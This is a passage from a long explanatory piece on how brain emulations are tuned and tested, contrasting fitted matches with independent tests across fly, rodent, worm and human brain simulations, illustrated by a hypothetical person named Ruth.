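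How soft a direction is depends on which recordings the engineers use. If they tuned an emulation only to Ruth's prefrontal signal, the strength of the connections from that region to the regions that control action would be a soft direction, so the emulation could match her prefrontal response to almonds without ever fetching any.

### What a few recorded neurons add

A wiring diagram rules out many circuits, but those that remain can still behave differently. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models of the fly's visual system to detect motion, all with the same wiring, and the models ended up with different values for the unmeasured parameters. One cell type, T4c, belongs to a family in which each type responds to motion in one of four directions. Liu points out that two groups of the trained models had T4c cells that preferred opposite directions, and that their average errors on the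 task were 5.297 and 5.316. A network that always reports no motion has an error of 5.77. At least one group has T4c backwards, and the task error gives almost no clue as to which, but a recording from a single T4c cell would show the correct direction.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, used pairs of artificial networks to study how far such recordings help in general. In each pair, the teacher stood in for a real brain, and the student had the teacher's wiring but not its single-neuron properties, such as how strongly each neuron responds to input. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the rest. Two of the teachers had wiring from real flies, one from the circuit that controls movement in the larva and the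 other from the circuit that tracks which way the adult fly is facing.

When Beiran and Litwin-Kumar gave the students the wiring, they predicted the unrecorded neurons well above chance from only a small number of recorded ones. Without the wiring, the students failed to predict them.

The number of neurons that had to be recorded depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to make up the neurons' activity. If ten thousand neurons all follow mixtures of three shared rhythms, the dimensionality is three, and recording a few well-chosen neurons is enough to infer what the others are doing.

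This is encouraging for brain emulation, since the recordings need not grow in proportion to the size of the brain. But the students had perfect wiring and the same kind of equations as their teachers, and Ruth's engineers would have neither. They would also have to rely on fMRI, which may not distinguish patterns of activity that single-cell recordings would. And the activity behind everything Ruth might want over a lifetime probably has many more dimensions than the activity behind one task.

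Researchers can also use Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory to estimate which neurons they should record to improve the predictions most. But they need the wiring to do this, and Ruth's engineers will have hers only after her death, when it is too late to record anything. While she is alive, they could use other people's wiring as a rough guide.

### Three ways to tune a comparison

Engineers can also narrow the possibilities by measuring the unknown numbers independently, and Liu's work on flies shows how much this can change. Liu studied a common argument: a model with an animal's real wiring performs better than one with shuffled wiring, so the wiring must matter for the task. That comparison depends on how researchers set the unmeasured numbers, and Liu compared three methods:

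* **Transferred tuning:** adjust the numbers until the model with the real wiring works, then use the same numbers with the shuffled wiring. Liu describes this as current practice.
* **Separate tuning:** adjust the numbers for each wiring independently.
* **Constrained tuning:** adjust them separately, but only within the range that independent measurements allow.

Tuning a model's settings on the real wiring and then reusing them for other wirings favours the real one. Liu proves that if two wirings are equally good on average, and you keep only the settings at which the first scores well, the first will look better on those settings. The same selection effect inflated the brain imaging correlations.

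Constrained tuning turned the real wiring's advantage of 0.09 into a deficit of 0.09 in the mushroom-body model. About 5,000 neurons there, called Kenyon cells, carry information about smells to 96 output neurons, and Liu's shuffled version changed which outputs each Kenyon cell had. Liu tried 200 combinations of values for seven unmeasured numbers and ran each ten times.

Separate tuning, the standard remedy for unfair comparisons in machine learning, gave the real wiring an advantage of 0.093. Transferred tuning, the biased method, gave it almost the same advantage, 0.091.

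Nearly all of this depended on the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype, which makes up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells. The real wiring tended to do better when the share was below about 17.7%, and never clearly did better above it. Earlier experiments had found α′β′ cells to be the most excitable subtype, so their share of active cells should be above 17.7%. But the model with the real wiring mostly learned well when the share was low, and it reached Liu's standard for learning in only 26 of the 105 combinations above 17.7%. Tuning the model until it worked therefore pushed the share towards values that real flies probably don't have.

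Liu then wrote down four predictions and repeated the analysis with 200 new combinations. All four held. The advantage of 0.120 with transferred tuning again became a deficit with constrained tuning, this time of 0.070. The deficit is less certain than the advantage, because only 11 of the new combinations both had a share above 17.7% and allowed the model with the real wiring to learn.

Imaging gives a direct estimate of the α′β′ share of active cells. On average, an odour activates about 30% of α′β′ cells, 10% of a second subtype and 7% of a third. Given the number of cells of each subtype, the share is about 44%. Liu ran 120 combinations with shares between 34% and 50%, and the model with the real wiring learned in one of them. Its final accuracy averaged 0.51, where guessing gives 0.5. Models with shuffled wiring learned in 34% of the combinations. Liu suggests that the model may lack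 a feedback mechanism, that its readout of the α′β′ cells may be wrong, or that the learning task may not match the imaging conditions.

Ruth's engineers could make the same mistake. If their model of the prefrontal cortex left out an important mechanism, tuning could compensate by giving some type of neuron an unrealistic firing rate, and the emulation would still match her value signals. They would discover the fault only if they had measured that firing rate in other people or in tissue and kept the emulation within the measured range. Such limits reduce degeneracy and can also expose a faulty model, as the imaging did here.

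### When a good circuit fails to match

The previous section argued that failing to match after tuning is strong evidence against an emulation, but another of Liu's tests qualifies this. Liu took the ten best fly-vision models and rotated their wiring by 180 degrees. The rotated circuit is just as capable as the original if its readout stage reverses the direction of motion. Liu calculated that its error could come within about 0.07 of the original's.

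When Liu kept all the other numbers the same, however, the rotated circuit's error was 7.01, compared with 5.25 for the original. An error of 7.01 is worse than that from always reporting no motion. A circuit that really was damaged, because Liu had scrambled its connections, had an error of 5.74. After 20,000 further rounds of training in five of the models, the rotated circuit's error had fallen to 5.60, but the scrambled circuit's was still lower, at 5.47.

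Liu thinks the good solution probably lies far from the starting point in soft directions, where training moves slowly, but hasn't measured this. If Liu is right, engineers who start from bad guesses could reject a good emulation of Ruth. They should tune from several starting points before treating a failure as evidence against the wiring.

### Value or familiarity

Two emulations can match the same prefrontal signal and still have different preferences. In a simplified example, the snacks Ruth values most are also the ones she has eaten most often, because people mostly buy what they like. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex follows how much she values a snack in one emulation and how often she has eaten it in the other. The figures are invented, and the signals are in arbitrary units.

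| Snack | Ruth's bid | Times eaten last year | Recorded signal | Value emulation | Familiarity emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salted almonds | €3.80 | 39 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Crisps | €3.00 | 28 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Oat biscuit | €2.00 | 22 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Rice cakes | €1.00 | 9 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Liquorice | €0.20 | 1 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.9 |

The value emulation's signal is the bid in euros minus 2, and the familiarity emulation's is the number of times the person has eaten the food divided by 10, minus 2. Both match the recordings to within 0.1, but the familiarity emulation fits slightly better, so the engineers will choose the wrong emulation if they choose the one with the best match.

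Holding back some of these trials wouldn't help tell the two emulations apart. Both would predict a second session with the same snacks about equally well, and also a session with other snacks from Ruth's kitchen, as long as she eats what she likes.

A snack that Ruth would love but has never eaten can separate the two emulations. Suppose she sees a picture of such a snack, a pistachio cake, and bids €3.50 for it. The value emulation predicts a signal of 1.5, and the familiarity emulation predicts −2.0. A snack she dislikes but has eaten often also works. If the only crackers at Ruth's workplace are ones she dislikes, she might have eaten them 40 times and still bid only €0.50 for them. The value emulation then predicts −1.5, and the familiarity emulation predicts 2.0.

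Real fMRI readings are much noisier than the ones in the table. If a single trial had noise with a standard deviation of 3.5, as large as the gap between the two predictions, one picture of a cake would do little to show which prediction was right. Averaging 16 trials with different unfamiliar treats would cut the standard deviation to about 0.9. If the engineers then picked whichever prediction was nearer to the average, they would choose wrongly about 2% of the time.

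The cake trials are informative because the two emulations make different predictions about them, but they are evidence against only the emulations that predict them wrongly. A third emulation whose signal depended on how much fat a snack appears to contain might be right about both the cake and the almonds. To rule it out, the engineers would need to record Ruth's response to a fatty food she dislikes.

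Someone also has to think of these rivals while Ruth is alive, because after her death nobody can record her response to a pistachio cake. If all her sessions used familiar snacks, even perfect data from them would not let the engineers tell the two emulations apart.

### Synthetic brains with a known answer

Nobody can inspect Ruth's emulation to check whether it uses the same mechanism as her brain, because nobody knows what that mechanism is. Researchers can make this check when they emulate an artificial brain that they designed themselves.

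This is the idea behind the Brain Emulation Challenge, a project of the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes whole-brain emulation. According to the Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the organisers generate synthetic brains with known circuits, along with the kind of data that researchers would collect from real ones. Entrants try to reconstruct a working emulation from the data. The Foundation scores each entry on how closely its structure resembles the hidden circuit and on whether it turns inputs into the same outputs. The organisers plan to start with simple virtual tissue and make it more complex. In December 2025 the Challenge hadn't launched yet, and the Foundation wrote that there was no validated working model of any brain, even for animals with a few hundred neurons.

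The same method could measure how well a match with value signals indicates that an emulation is accurate. Researchers would build many synthetic brains that have preferences and put effort into getting what they prefer. They would produce a wiring diagram and simulated fMRI recordings of bidding from each brain, then tune an emulation to these as Ruth's engineers would. They could compare each emulation with its original in thousands of new situations, because the original would still be available.

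Suppose they did this 200 times, and 70 of the emulations were faithful, meaning they wanted what their originals wanted. Suppose 63 of those 70 matched the recorded value signals, and so did 104 of the 130 unfaithful ones. Then 63 of the 167 matching emulations would be faithful, or 38%, compared with 35% of all 200. The researchers could make the same count for a test on unfamiliar treats that they had left out of the tuning. These numbers are invented, but an experiment like this would produce real pass rates, which could replace the guessed ones in the odds calculation for Ruth.

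Liu ran a small test of this kind on the three tuning methods, using invented scores with a known true effect. In one scenario, the real wiring was worse by 0.045 at the settings that independent data allowed, and better only at settings the data ruled out. Transferred tuning gave the real wiring an advantage of 0.028, and separate tuning gave it one of 0.023. Constrained tuning came closest, with a deficit of 0.004, but still missed nearly all of the effect.

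Success rates on synthetic brains will probably be too optimistic, because designers can only include what they know about real brains. Emulations that use the same simplified neurons as the synthetic brains also have an advantage that Ruth's emulation wouldn't have. Researchers can remove this advantage by designing the emulations differently from the synthetic brains. *When predict can also explain* describes a test like this, in which a network that has learned to remember two on-off values generates artificial spikes, and researchers fit models with a different internal structure to those spikes.

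Entrants in the Challenge also receive an error report so that they can improve their methods. But a method improved many times on the same synthetic brains may do well on those and badly on others. To estimate how often a good fit would recover the truth for Ruth, the organisers would need new synthetic brains that no entrant had worked with.

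## What large brain simulations fit and what they leave for testing

Ruth's engineers have no earlier human emulation to learn from, but several groups have built large simulations of animal brains. Each group had to decide which recordings to use for tuning and which to leave for testing. The last row of the table describes a common kind of human brain model that treats each region as a single unit.

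| Model | What the builders tuned to activity or to a task | What they compared with recordings afterwards | What didn't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, eight areas of rat cortex | Input to nine groups of neurons, and a few settings for the animal's state | Three published experiments | The whole region fires in bursts at the setting used for the experiments |
| Allen Institute, mouse visual cortex | Strengths of connections within the cortex | How strongly neurons prefer one direction of movement | The flow of current across the layers |
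| Shiu and colleagues, whole fly brain | One number | 164 predictions | About 15 of the predictions |
| Lappalainen and colleagues, fly vision | 734 numbers, on a motion task | Published recordings of visual neurons | In some trained versions, one cell type prefers the wrong direction |
| Typical whole-brain network model of a person | Two or three numbers | Often nothing | Often unknown |

### The Blue Brain rule against retuning

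The Blue Brain Project, at the Swiss university EPFL, modelled the part of the rat's cortex that handles touch. Its 2015 model covered one column, a piece of tissue about half a millimetre wide that runs through all the layers of the cortex and contains about 30,000 neurons. In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, Isbister, Ecker and colleagues describe a later model that covers eight neighbouring areas with 4.2 million neurons.

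The project began before large wiring maps existed, so the model doesn't follow the traced wiring of a real brain. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the builders filled a virtual block of tissue with copies of neurons whose shapes researchers had reconstructed. The builders connected neurons wherever their branches came close enough, then removed connections until synapse density matched measurements.

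They then adjusted the density of ion channels (pores that let charged particles through the cell's membrane) in each kind of model neuron until it fired as real neurons of that kind do in a dish. Next, they simulated 50 pairs of connected neurons and made one neuron in each pair fire 35 times. They adjusted the synapses until the average effect on the other neuron, and the variation in that effect, matched laboratory recordings.

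After Isbister and colleagues set a parameter at one of these levels, they don't change it to improve results at a higher one. They argue that a synapse with the right effect on a single neuron should also contribute correctly to the activity of the whole network.

This rule keeps errors visible. In Liu's mushroom-body model, tuning hid a fault by moving the share of one cell type away from its measured value. The Blue Brain rule would have held that share at the value from the imaging data.

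Isbister and colleagues made at least one exception. The thalamus relays touch signals to the cortex, and they had no measurements for its connections to the excitatory neurons of layer 5. Normally they would have used the average strength of similar connections, but here they used the strength of the strongest one because of how the network responded in a later simulation.

They also used some data twice. Across 27 kinds of connection, the effect of a synapse in the model correlates at 0.99 with laboratory measurements, which they present as validation. But they explain that such recordings are so rare that they included all the sources they had used to set the synapses' parameters. The correlation therefore shows that the fitting worked, and isn't evidence about the many kinds of connection that nobody has measured, whose strengths they filled in from similar ones.

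### Ten numbers in place of the rest of the brain

The first simulations produced no activity. A real patch of cortex gets much of its input from elsewhere in the brain, and Isbister and colleagues estimated that the full model was missing about two synapses for every one it included. In the seven-column piece they used for most experiments, the ratio was seven to one.

To replace this input, they fed each neuron a randomly fluctuating signal. Giving every neuron the same amount left some groups silent and made others very active, or set off bursts in which the whole network fired together. So they gave a separate amount to each of nine groups: the excitatory and the inhibitory neurons of layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6, and the inhibitory neurons of layer 1. (Excitatory neurons make other neurons more likely to fire, and inhibitory ones make them less likely to.) These nine amounts, and a tenth number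 for how noisy the input is, are the only free parameters that Isbister and colleagues count at this level. They set the amounts by aiming for

target firing rate of a group = P × rate recorded in living animals

where P is a fraction between 0.1 and 1. They need P because electrodes in living tissue pick up busy neurons more easily than quiet ones, so the recorded averages are too high by an unknown factor. For each value of P, an algorithm first worked out how much input made unconnected neurons fire at a given rate. It then connected the neurons, measured how their rates changed, and corrected the input. After five rounds of ten simulations, each 6.5 seconds long, the nine groups were close to their targets.

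Isbister and colleagues list the match with these firing rates among their validations, but it is a result of calibration, since they adjusted the input until the rates matched. For the inhibitory neurons of layers 1 and 6, the target was the average rate of the inhibitory neurons in the other layers rather than a measurement.

A more convincing check compares the input each group needed with the number of synapses its neurons lack. The two correlate strongly, even though the algorithm had no information about missing synapses. If the input had been compensating for some unrelated fault in the model, there would be little reason to expect this correlation.

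### Two experiments for calibration, three for testing

Isbister and colleagues recreated five published laboratory experiments with the model and call this strong validation. They used two of the five for calibration, which leaves three as tests.

The first two concern whiskers. In one, researchers flicked a single whisker of an anaesthetised rat, and in the other, awake mice touched an object with a whisker. To simulate the flick, Isbister and colleagues activated 5%, 10% or 15% of the nerve fibres arriving from the thalamus, at times drawn from recordings of real thalamic neurons. They tried 72 combinations of the share of fibres, the value of P, the noise in the background input, and the concentration of calcium around the cells, which affects how reliably synapses work. So they could adjust three more numbers besides the ten free parameters, though measurements limited the range of some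 of them.

A combination passed if the response in each group began no more than 10 milliseconds later than in the animal, didn't fade much later, and didn't rise again afterwards. Of the 72 combinations, 21 (29%) passed. The odds calculation for Ruth needs pass rates like this, but all 72 combinations share the same wiring, so this one measures how often a different setting passes, not how often a wrong circuit would. In the published reviews of *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, one reviewer suggests that how soon a response begins depends largely on how far the signal travels and how many synapses it crosses. If so, many wrong circuits would respond on time.

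The combinations that passed had low values of P, mostly between 0.1 and 0.5. Isbister and colleagues treat this as a prediction that neurons in living animals fire much less often than electrode recordings suggest. The middle of the range, 0.3, agrees with an earlier estimate by other researchers and with a more recent study of recording bias. The more recent study used this same model, so it adds less support than an independent study would.

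They then fixed one combination, with P at 0.3, and used it for the other three experiments.

Varani and colleagues used light to switch off excitatory neurons in layer 4 of mice while holding a whisker to one side, and found weaker responses in layer 2/3. Isbister and colleagues set the strength of the simulated light so that it lowered the voltage of layer 4 neurons by about 10 millivolts, as in the mice. The simulated response in layer 2/3 also fell, without any tuning to make it do so. When they instead cut only the direct connections between the two layers, which no one can yet do in an animal, they got almost the same result.

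**Responses to contrast.** Shapiro and colleagues showed mice striped patterns of different contrast while activating certain inhibitory neurons with light. To recreate this, Isbister and colleagues tried 45 versions of the visual input and kept one in which the excitatory neurons responded strongly and their responses rose with contrast and then levelled off. The shape of that curve was therefore calibrated. The effect of activating the inhibitory neurons was a test, and the model mostly matched the mice. Those neurons responded more and the excitatory ones less. But a second type of inhibitory neuron didn't respond reliably to contrast in the model, though it had in the mice.

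**Rate and synchrony.** Prince and colleagues stimulated ten neurons at a time in slices of mouse cortex and measured how well different inhibitory neurons picked up the signal. In the model, stimulating ten neurons had little effect, but stimulating a thousand gave a clear signal. Isbister and colleagues had expected the model to differ from the slices, because synapses are less reliable in a living brain than in a slice. This comparison is the weakest test of the three because the model could hardly have failed it. A result like the one in slices would have confirmed the experiment, and a different one counts as a prediction about living brains.

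After Isbister and colleagues had set their model's parameters, a reviewer suggested a more demanding test. Other researchers had found that stimulating certain inhibitory neurons in mice can paradoxically make those neurons fire less. The model reproduced this effect, but only in layer 6 and only during high-contrast patterns, whereas the mice weren't performing any task. The partial match is informative because the model's builders hadn't considered the effect when they set the parameters.

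### Where the Blue Brain model fell short

When Isbister and colleagues ran all eight areas together at P = 0.3, the setting from the column experiments, the whole network fired in bursts. The highest P without bursts was 0.25. They interpret this as a prediction that the real tissue can't sustain higher rates. The bursts might also come from a fault in the model, since the full version gives each neuron 45% more synapses on average than the seven-column piece but keeps the background input calibrated for the smaller piece.

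Other discrepancies are smaller. After a whisker flick, inhibitory neurons in layer 4 respond later than in rats, and excitatory neurons in layers 4 and 5 respond slightly too weakly. One pathway from the thalamus also seems too weak. In the full model, short bouts of spontaneous activity occur only in layer 6, whereas in recordings from rats they occur in layers 5 and 6.

Isbister and colleagues also rewired the seven-column piece to follow rules that an electron microscope study had found in mice, for example that certain inhibitory neurons connect mostly near the cell bodies of their targets. After adjusting the background input again, they reached the same target firing rates with the new wiring, which is degeneracy on a large scale. When a whisker moves, the rewired version responds more strongly in layer 2/3 and later in every layer than the original.

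One reviewer doubted that a single set of parameters reproduces all the results, because the builders vary the overall level of stimulation. Isbister and colleagues replied that the settings they vary represent unknowns in the living animal, and that all the later column experiments use one combination of settings. The reply is fair for the columns, but that combination is the one that produces bursts in the full model.

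The reviewer also pointed out that the model represents the touch areas that don't serve the whiskers, but most of the comparisons use whisker data and one uses visual data. Isbister and colleagues agreed this was a weakness and said they knew of no similar recordings from those touch areas. Most of the figures also cover only one or a few columns. After the revision, the reviewer wrote that these limitations "mostly remain, but they are much better acknowledged".

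Zanichelli and colleagues report a broader criticism by the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac that the project's wiring is realistic only statistically, because it isn't based on a direct map. That may be acceptable for studying how rat cortex works in general, but it would not be for Ruth, because two people could have the same wiring statistics and quite different tastes.

### Tuned connections in the mouse visual cortex

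In 2020, Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute published a model of the mouse's visual cortex, built using an approach the Blue Brain rule forbids. They modelled about 52,000 neurons in detail and surrounded them with 179,000 simpler ones, so that the detailed neurons wouldn't be at an artificial edge. They set the strength of the input from the thalamus to match measured currents. Then they adjusted the connections within the cortex, layer by layer, until the neurons' activity matched recordings from mice.

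Next, Billeh and colleagues showed the model drifting stripes and compared its responses with the recordings. The average firing rates are a weak test, because the team had tuned the connections to produce realistic rates. How strongly the neurons prefer one direction or orientation is a better test, since a target for the average rate doesn't determine it. But the team had also connected the inputs from the thalamus in a way that would give the neurons their known preferences, so the test was mainly whether those preferences survived, at the right strength, once thousands of cortical neurons were influencing one another.

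Billeh and colleagues also changed the model's architecture and checked which versions matched the recordings better. From this they predicted how the real cortex is wired, and independent experiments later confirmed some of the predictions. This is a sensible use of data, but responses that helped choose an architecture can't also test it independently.

From voltages recorded at many depths, researchers can calculate where current flows into and out of neurons. In 2023, Rimehaug and colleagues found that this pattern in the model was inconsistent with recordings from mice, a discrepancy that the earlier match had not revealed. They improved the pattern by changing the strengths of connections and adding feedback from other areas. The current pattern was a good test of the original model, but it then became part of the calibration, so the improved model needs to be tested against some other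 measurement.

Wang and colleagues (2025) later trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films. They tested it on new visual stimuli and on held-out recordings, which separates fitting from testing more cleanly than either of the large cortical simulations does. But because their network leaves out the wiring, it is a simulation and not an emulation.

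### Fly models, tuned on a taste and on a film

After fitting the one free number in their 2024 model of the whole fly brain, Shiu and colleagues tested its predictions in three ways. They compared the predicted activity with recordings from calcium imaging, in which neurons glow when active. They silenced neurons in live flies to see whether a behaviour depended on them, and switched neurons on with light to see whether this was enough to trigger the behaviour.

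Many of these predictions concern feeding, the behaviour used to calibrate the model, so some success there was likely. Antennal grooming, in which a fly cleans its antennae after something touches them, is a harder test. The value chosen to make sugar activate a feeding neuron also had to work for touch, in a circuit that wasn't used to set it. The model also led Shiu and colleagues to discover that a little-understood type of taste neuron inhibits feeding.

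The model leaves out much of what makes a fly want food. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them. It treats neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine as ordinary excitatory neurons, although these chemicals can change how a whole circuit behaves. A hungry fly and a full one have the same wiring, so the model represents them identically. Shiu and colleagues' 91% success rate is good evidence about the effects of activating taste or touch neurons, but not about motivation.

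In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues set the 734 parameters of their model of the fly's visual system without using any recordings of neurons. They trained it to estimate the direction and speed of movement at every point in an animated film. This left published recordings of the fly's visual system available as a test. The model reproduced several findings from those recordings, including which cells respond to light getting brighter and which to it getting darker. When they removed the measured wiring, or the information about which synapses excite and which inhibit, the results got much worse.

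The test was slightly easier than it looks, because researchers already knew from earlier recordings that this circuit detects motion, which gave them a reason to train the model on motion. The model could still fail, and the trained versions with backward T4c cells did.

To copy this method and train her emulation on a task without using recordings of her brain, Ruth's engineers would need a task with a known right answer. In motion detection, they could get the answer from the film, but in wanting, the right answer is whatever Ruth wanted, which they could know only from her choices, bids and other behaviour. If they trained the emulation on her bids, they could still test it against her brain recordings, but no longer against those bids.

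Cowley and colleagues recorded 459 pairs of flies during courtship and trained a network to predict the male's movements and song from what he saw. In some of the males they had silenced one of 23 types of visual neuron, and they switched off the corresponding unit in the network when training it on those flies. They then recorded the responses of five of these neuron types in real flies, and the network's units correlated with them at 0.35. That correlation is modest, but it is harder to dismiss than a high score on training data, because the network was trained only on behaviour.

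Researchers have since used both connectome-based fly models. One group used Shiu and colleagues' model to find the circuits that make a walking fly stop in different situations. The builders of NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body, gave it Lappalainen and colleagues' network as a visual system so that it could follow another fly. These uses make the 2024 results more credible, though Liu's 2026 work showed how much such conclusions can depend on the way researchers set the unmeasured parameters.

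### OpenWorm's levels of testing

The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal, from ion channels to crawling. Its developers use a software framework called SciUnit to compare the model with experiments at several levels. They compare simulated neural activity with calcium imaging, and the simulated worm's movements with tracking data from real worms.

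Testing at several levels makes it easier to locate a fault. If the simulated neurons behave correctly but the simulated worm crawls badly, the trouble probably lies in the connections or the body. But a level adds independent evidence only if its data weren't used for tuning. This is hard for the ion channels, because researchers have measured only a few of them in the real worm and the developers had to borrow values from other species.

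OpenWorm's simulated worm can crawl, but it can't yet follow a smell, seek a preferred temperature or learn. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the nervous system to the body but not back. The movement test can therefore show that the neurons produce realistic movement, but not that the worm responds to anything it senses.

BAAIWorm, a newer model that builds on OpenWorm, includes that feedback, and its simulated worm moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. The model has 136 neurons, and its builders adjusted the synapses until it reproduced recorded activity. They then compared the correlations between pairs of neurons in the model with those in calcium imaging and found a mean squared error of 0.076. This is largely a calibration result, and the fit is not very close. The typical error in a correlation is about 0.28 (the square root of 0.076), on a scale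 from −1 to 1.

### Whole-brain network models of people

Models of the whole human brain often rely on the same kind of comparison. A whole-brain network model usually divides the brain into somewhere between several dozen and a few hundred regions, and represents the average activity of each with one or two equations. Diffusion MRI, a scan that follows the movement of water along nerve fibres, gives an estimate of how strongly each pair of regions is connected. Ruth could have such a scan while she was alive. In simplified form,

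input to region i = G × Σⱼ (Cᵢⱼ × activity of region j) + noise

where Cᵢⱼ is the estimated strength of the connection from region j to region i. The modeller adjusts G, which strengthens or weakens all the connections together, and the size of the noise. A third adjustable number often sets how fast signals travel between regions.

Large brain simulations are usually fitted to functional connectivity, which is the correlation between the BOLD signals of each pair of regions while a person rests in the scanner. If G, the strength of coupling between regions, is very small, the simulated regions fluctuate independently and the correlations are close to 0. If G is very large, all the regions fluctuate together. At some value in between, the simulated correlations look most like the recorded ones.

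Suppose a modeller divides Ruth's brain into 80 regions, which gives 80 × 79 ÷ 2 = 3,160 pairs. The modeller simulates a scan for each of the 200 combinations of 20 values of G and 10 noise levels, and keeps the combination whose 3,160 correlations agree best with Ruth's. Suppose the agreement, itself measured as a correlation, is 0.5. Reporting this 0.5 as a validation would be double dipping, because the modeller used Ruth's recordings to choose the combination.

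Overfitting has probably added little to the 0.5, because the model has only two adjustable numbers. A more serious problem is that much simpler models may match almost as well. Strongly connected regions tend to have correlated activity, so the connection strengths from the diffusion scan might correlate at 0.45 with Ruth's functional connectivity without any simulation. (Both figures are invented.) The equations would then have added hardly anything to the match. Modellers should report this baseline beside the score. They could also choose G using some of Ruth's sessions and report the agreement with the others. That would be a test, though an easy one if she was resting in all of them.

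Some newer versions give each region its own adjustable numbers, which can mean hundreds of parameters, so reserved recordings matter more for them.

Even an excellent match with resting recordings would be little evidence that a model reproduces Ruth's tastes. Functional connectivity is averaged over several minutes and doesn't include her response to a picture of almonds. Because the fit doesn't use her bidding sessions, a modeller could use them to test whether anything like her value signals appears in the model. The next section covers the Digital Brain, a far larger simulation whose builders compared it with one person's ratings of pictures.

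### What would count as behaving like the original

In their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues found that the field has no standard criteria for judging emulations. The first standard benchmarks test how well models predict future neural activity from past recordings and wiring. The team thinks this isn't enough, and calls for tests of behaviour in a real or simulated body and of how a model responds to controlled disturbances, such as silencing particular neurons. One of their reasons is that more than one set of parameters can often fit recordings of undisturbed activity equally well.

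They also scored existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model did well on all of them, and some features didn't appear in any model. Their scale for what an emulation should reproduce covers the complexity of its behaviour, the traits that define a personality, how it copes with unfamiliar situations, and how long it can go on learning, but it doesn't list motivation separately. An emulation could perhaps score high on complex behaviour and still put far less effort than the original person did into getting what they cared about.

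Behaviour can also come from tuning. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a detailed simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to control it, partly by having it imitate recorded movements of real flies. The simulated fly walks and flies along realistic paths, makes rapid turns and keeps its height over uneven ground, although the network has none of a real fly's wiring. If someone trained Ruth's emulation this way on films of her reaching for the almonds, it could learn to reach for them whether or not it wanted them.

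## A simulated brain that predicted one person's ratings of pictures

The Digital Brain, a simulation from Fudan University in Shanghai, is probably the published model closest to what Ruth's engineers would attempt. Its builders scanned one man, Jianfeng Feng, who is also an author of the paper about it. They tuned the model to his recorded brain activity and used it to predict how pleasant he had found 30 pictures. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.575 between the predicted ratings and his real ones.

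### What came from his scans

The largest version has 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors, which took 65 seconds to simulate one second of activity when the neurons fired about seven times a second. It uses simple neurons that fire at a threshold, like those in Shiu and colleagues' fly model.

The team divided the neurons among 23,863 three-millimetre voxels according to how much grey matter Feng had in each. They used diffusion MRI to set how likely neurons in one voxel were to connect to neurons in another. They did not trace his individual neurons, so the connections are random apart from these probabilities. The wiring between layers of the cortex follows data from cats, and the density of synapses comes from earlier PET studies.

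The model lacks much of what matters for wanting. It has receptors only for glutamate and GABA, the brain's main excitatory and inhibitory messengers, so dopamine can't affect it. Its synapses don't change with experience, and its cortical neurons have about 1,000 inputs each, while real ones may have 10,000.

The free parameters are the maximum conductances of the synapses, which set how strongly the synapses act on each neuron. There are too many to fit one by one, so Lu and colleagues assumed that neurons of the same type in the same voxel, or in the same layer of a cortical voxel, have conductances drawn from a shared distribution. They fitted these distributions on a version with 200 million neurons, then drew the larger model's conductances from them.

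### The assimilation loop

They adjusted the model by data assimilation, which weather forecasters also use. It means repeatedly correcting a running simulation towards incoming measurements. The manuscript version, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, has a supplement that gives the equations. The scanner took a reading of every voxel every 0.8 seconds, and for each reading the loop runs roughly like this:

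1. Run many copies of the model, with slightly different conductances, forward by 0.8 seconds.
2. Calculate the BOLD signal that each copy's firing would produce, using equations for blood flow, blood volume and oxygen.
3. Compare this with Feng's reading in each voxel.
4. Correct the conductances and the hidden state of each copy, such as its voltages.
5. Blend the correction based on each voxel's own reading with the corrections based on all the others.
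6. Start the next 0.8 seconds from the corrected copies.

For a single quantity and a single voxel, the correction in step 4 is

corrected value = predicted value + K × (recorded signal − predicted signal)

K = covariance of the quantity with the predicted signal ÷ (variance of the predicted signal + variance of the measurement noise)

where the covariance and the variance of the predicted signal are taken across the copies. Suppose the copies predict an average signal of 0.4 and the scanner recorded 0.7. If the predictions have a variance of 0.04, the noise a variance of 0.01, and conductance and signal a covariance of 0.03, then K is 0.6 and the average conductance rises by 0.18. The same rule corrects the simulated signal itself. Its K is 0.04 ÷ 0.05, or 0.8, so it moves from 0.4 to 0.64, most of the way to the recorded value. (These numbers are invented.)

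Weather forecasters judge such a system by how well it predicts the next measurements before they arrive. The best-known figure for the Digital Brain comes from an easier test.

### Why 0.93 is a fitted number

Feng rested in the scanner for a little over five minutes, and the team fitted the model to the recording in every voxel. The simulated signal correlated with that same recording at 0.93, averaged over all voxels.

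The team ran the model again after the assimilation, so the score doesn't come simply from nudging the signal. But in this second run the conductances followed the series of values estimated during assimilation, so they could change over the scan to fit the recording. Even one adjustable conductance per voxel would then supply one number for every reading. Each estimate starts from the last, which limits how fast the conductances can change. But the recording also changes slowly, because the team had filtered out everything faster than one cycle in ten seconds. After that filtering, the 400 readings from a voxel contain only about 58 independent numbers.

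The simulated signal trailed the recorded one, so Lu and colleagues compared each simulated reading with the recorded reading from two steps earlier. They chose two steps because this gave the highest average correlation at rest. A program that simulated no neurons and just repeated Feng's signal two steps late would score a perfect 1 on this measure.

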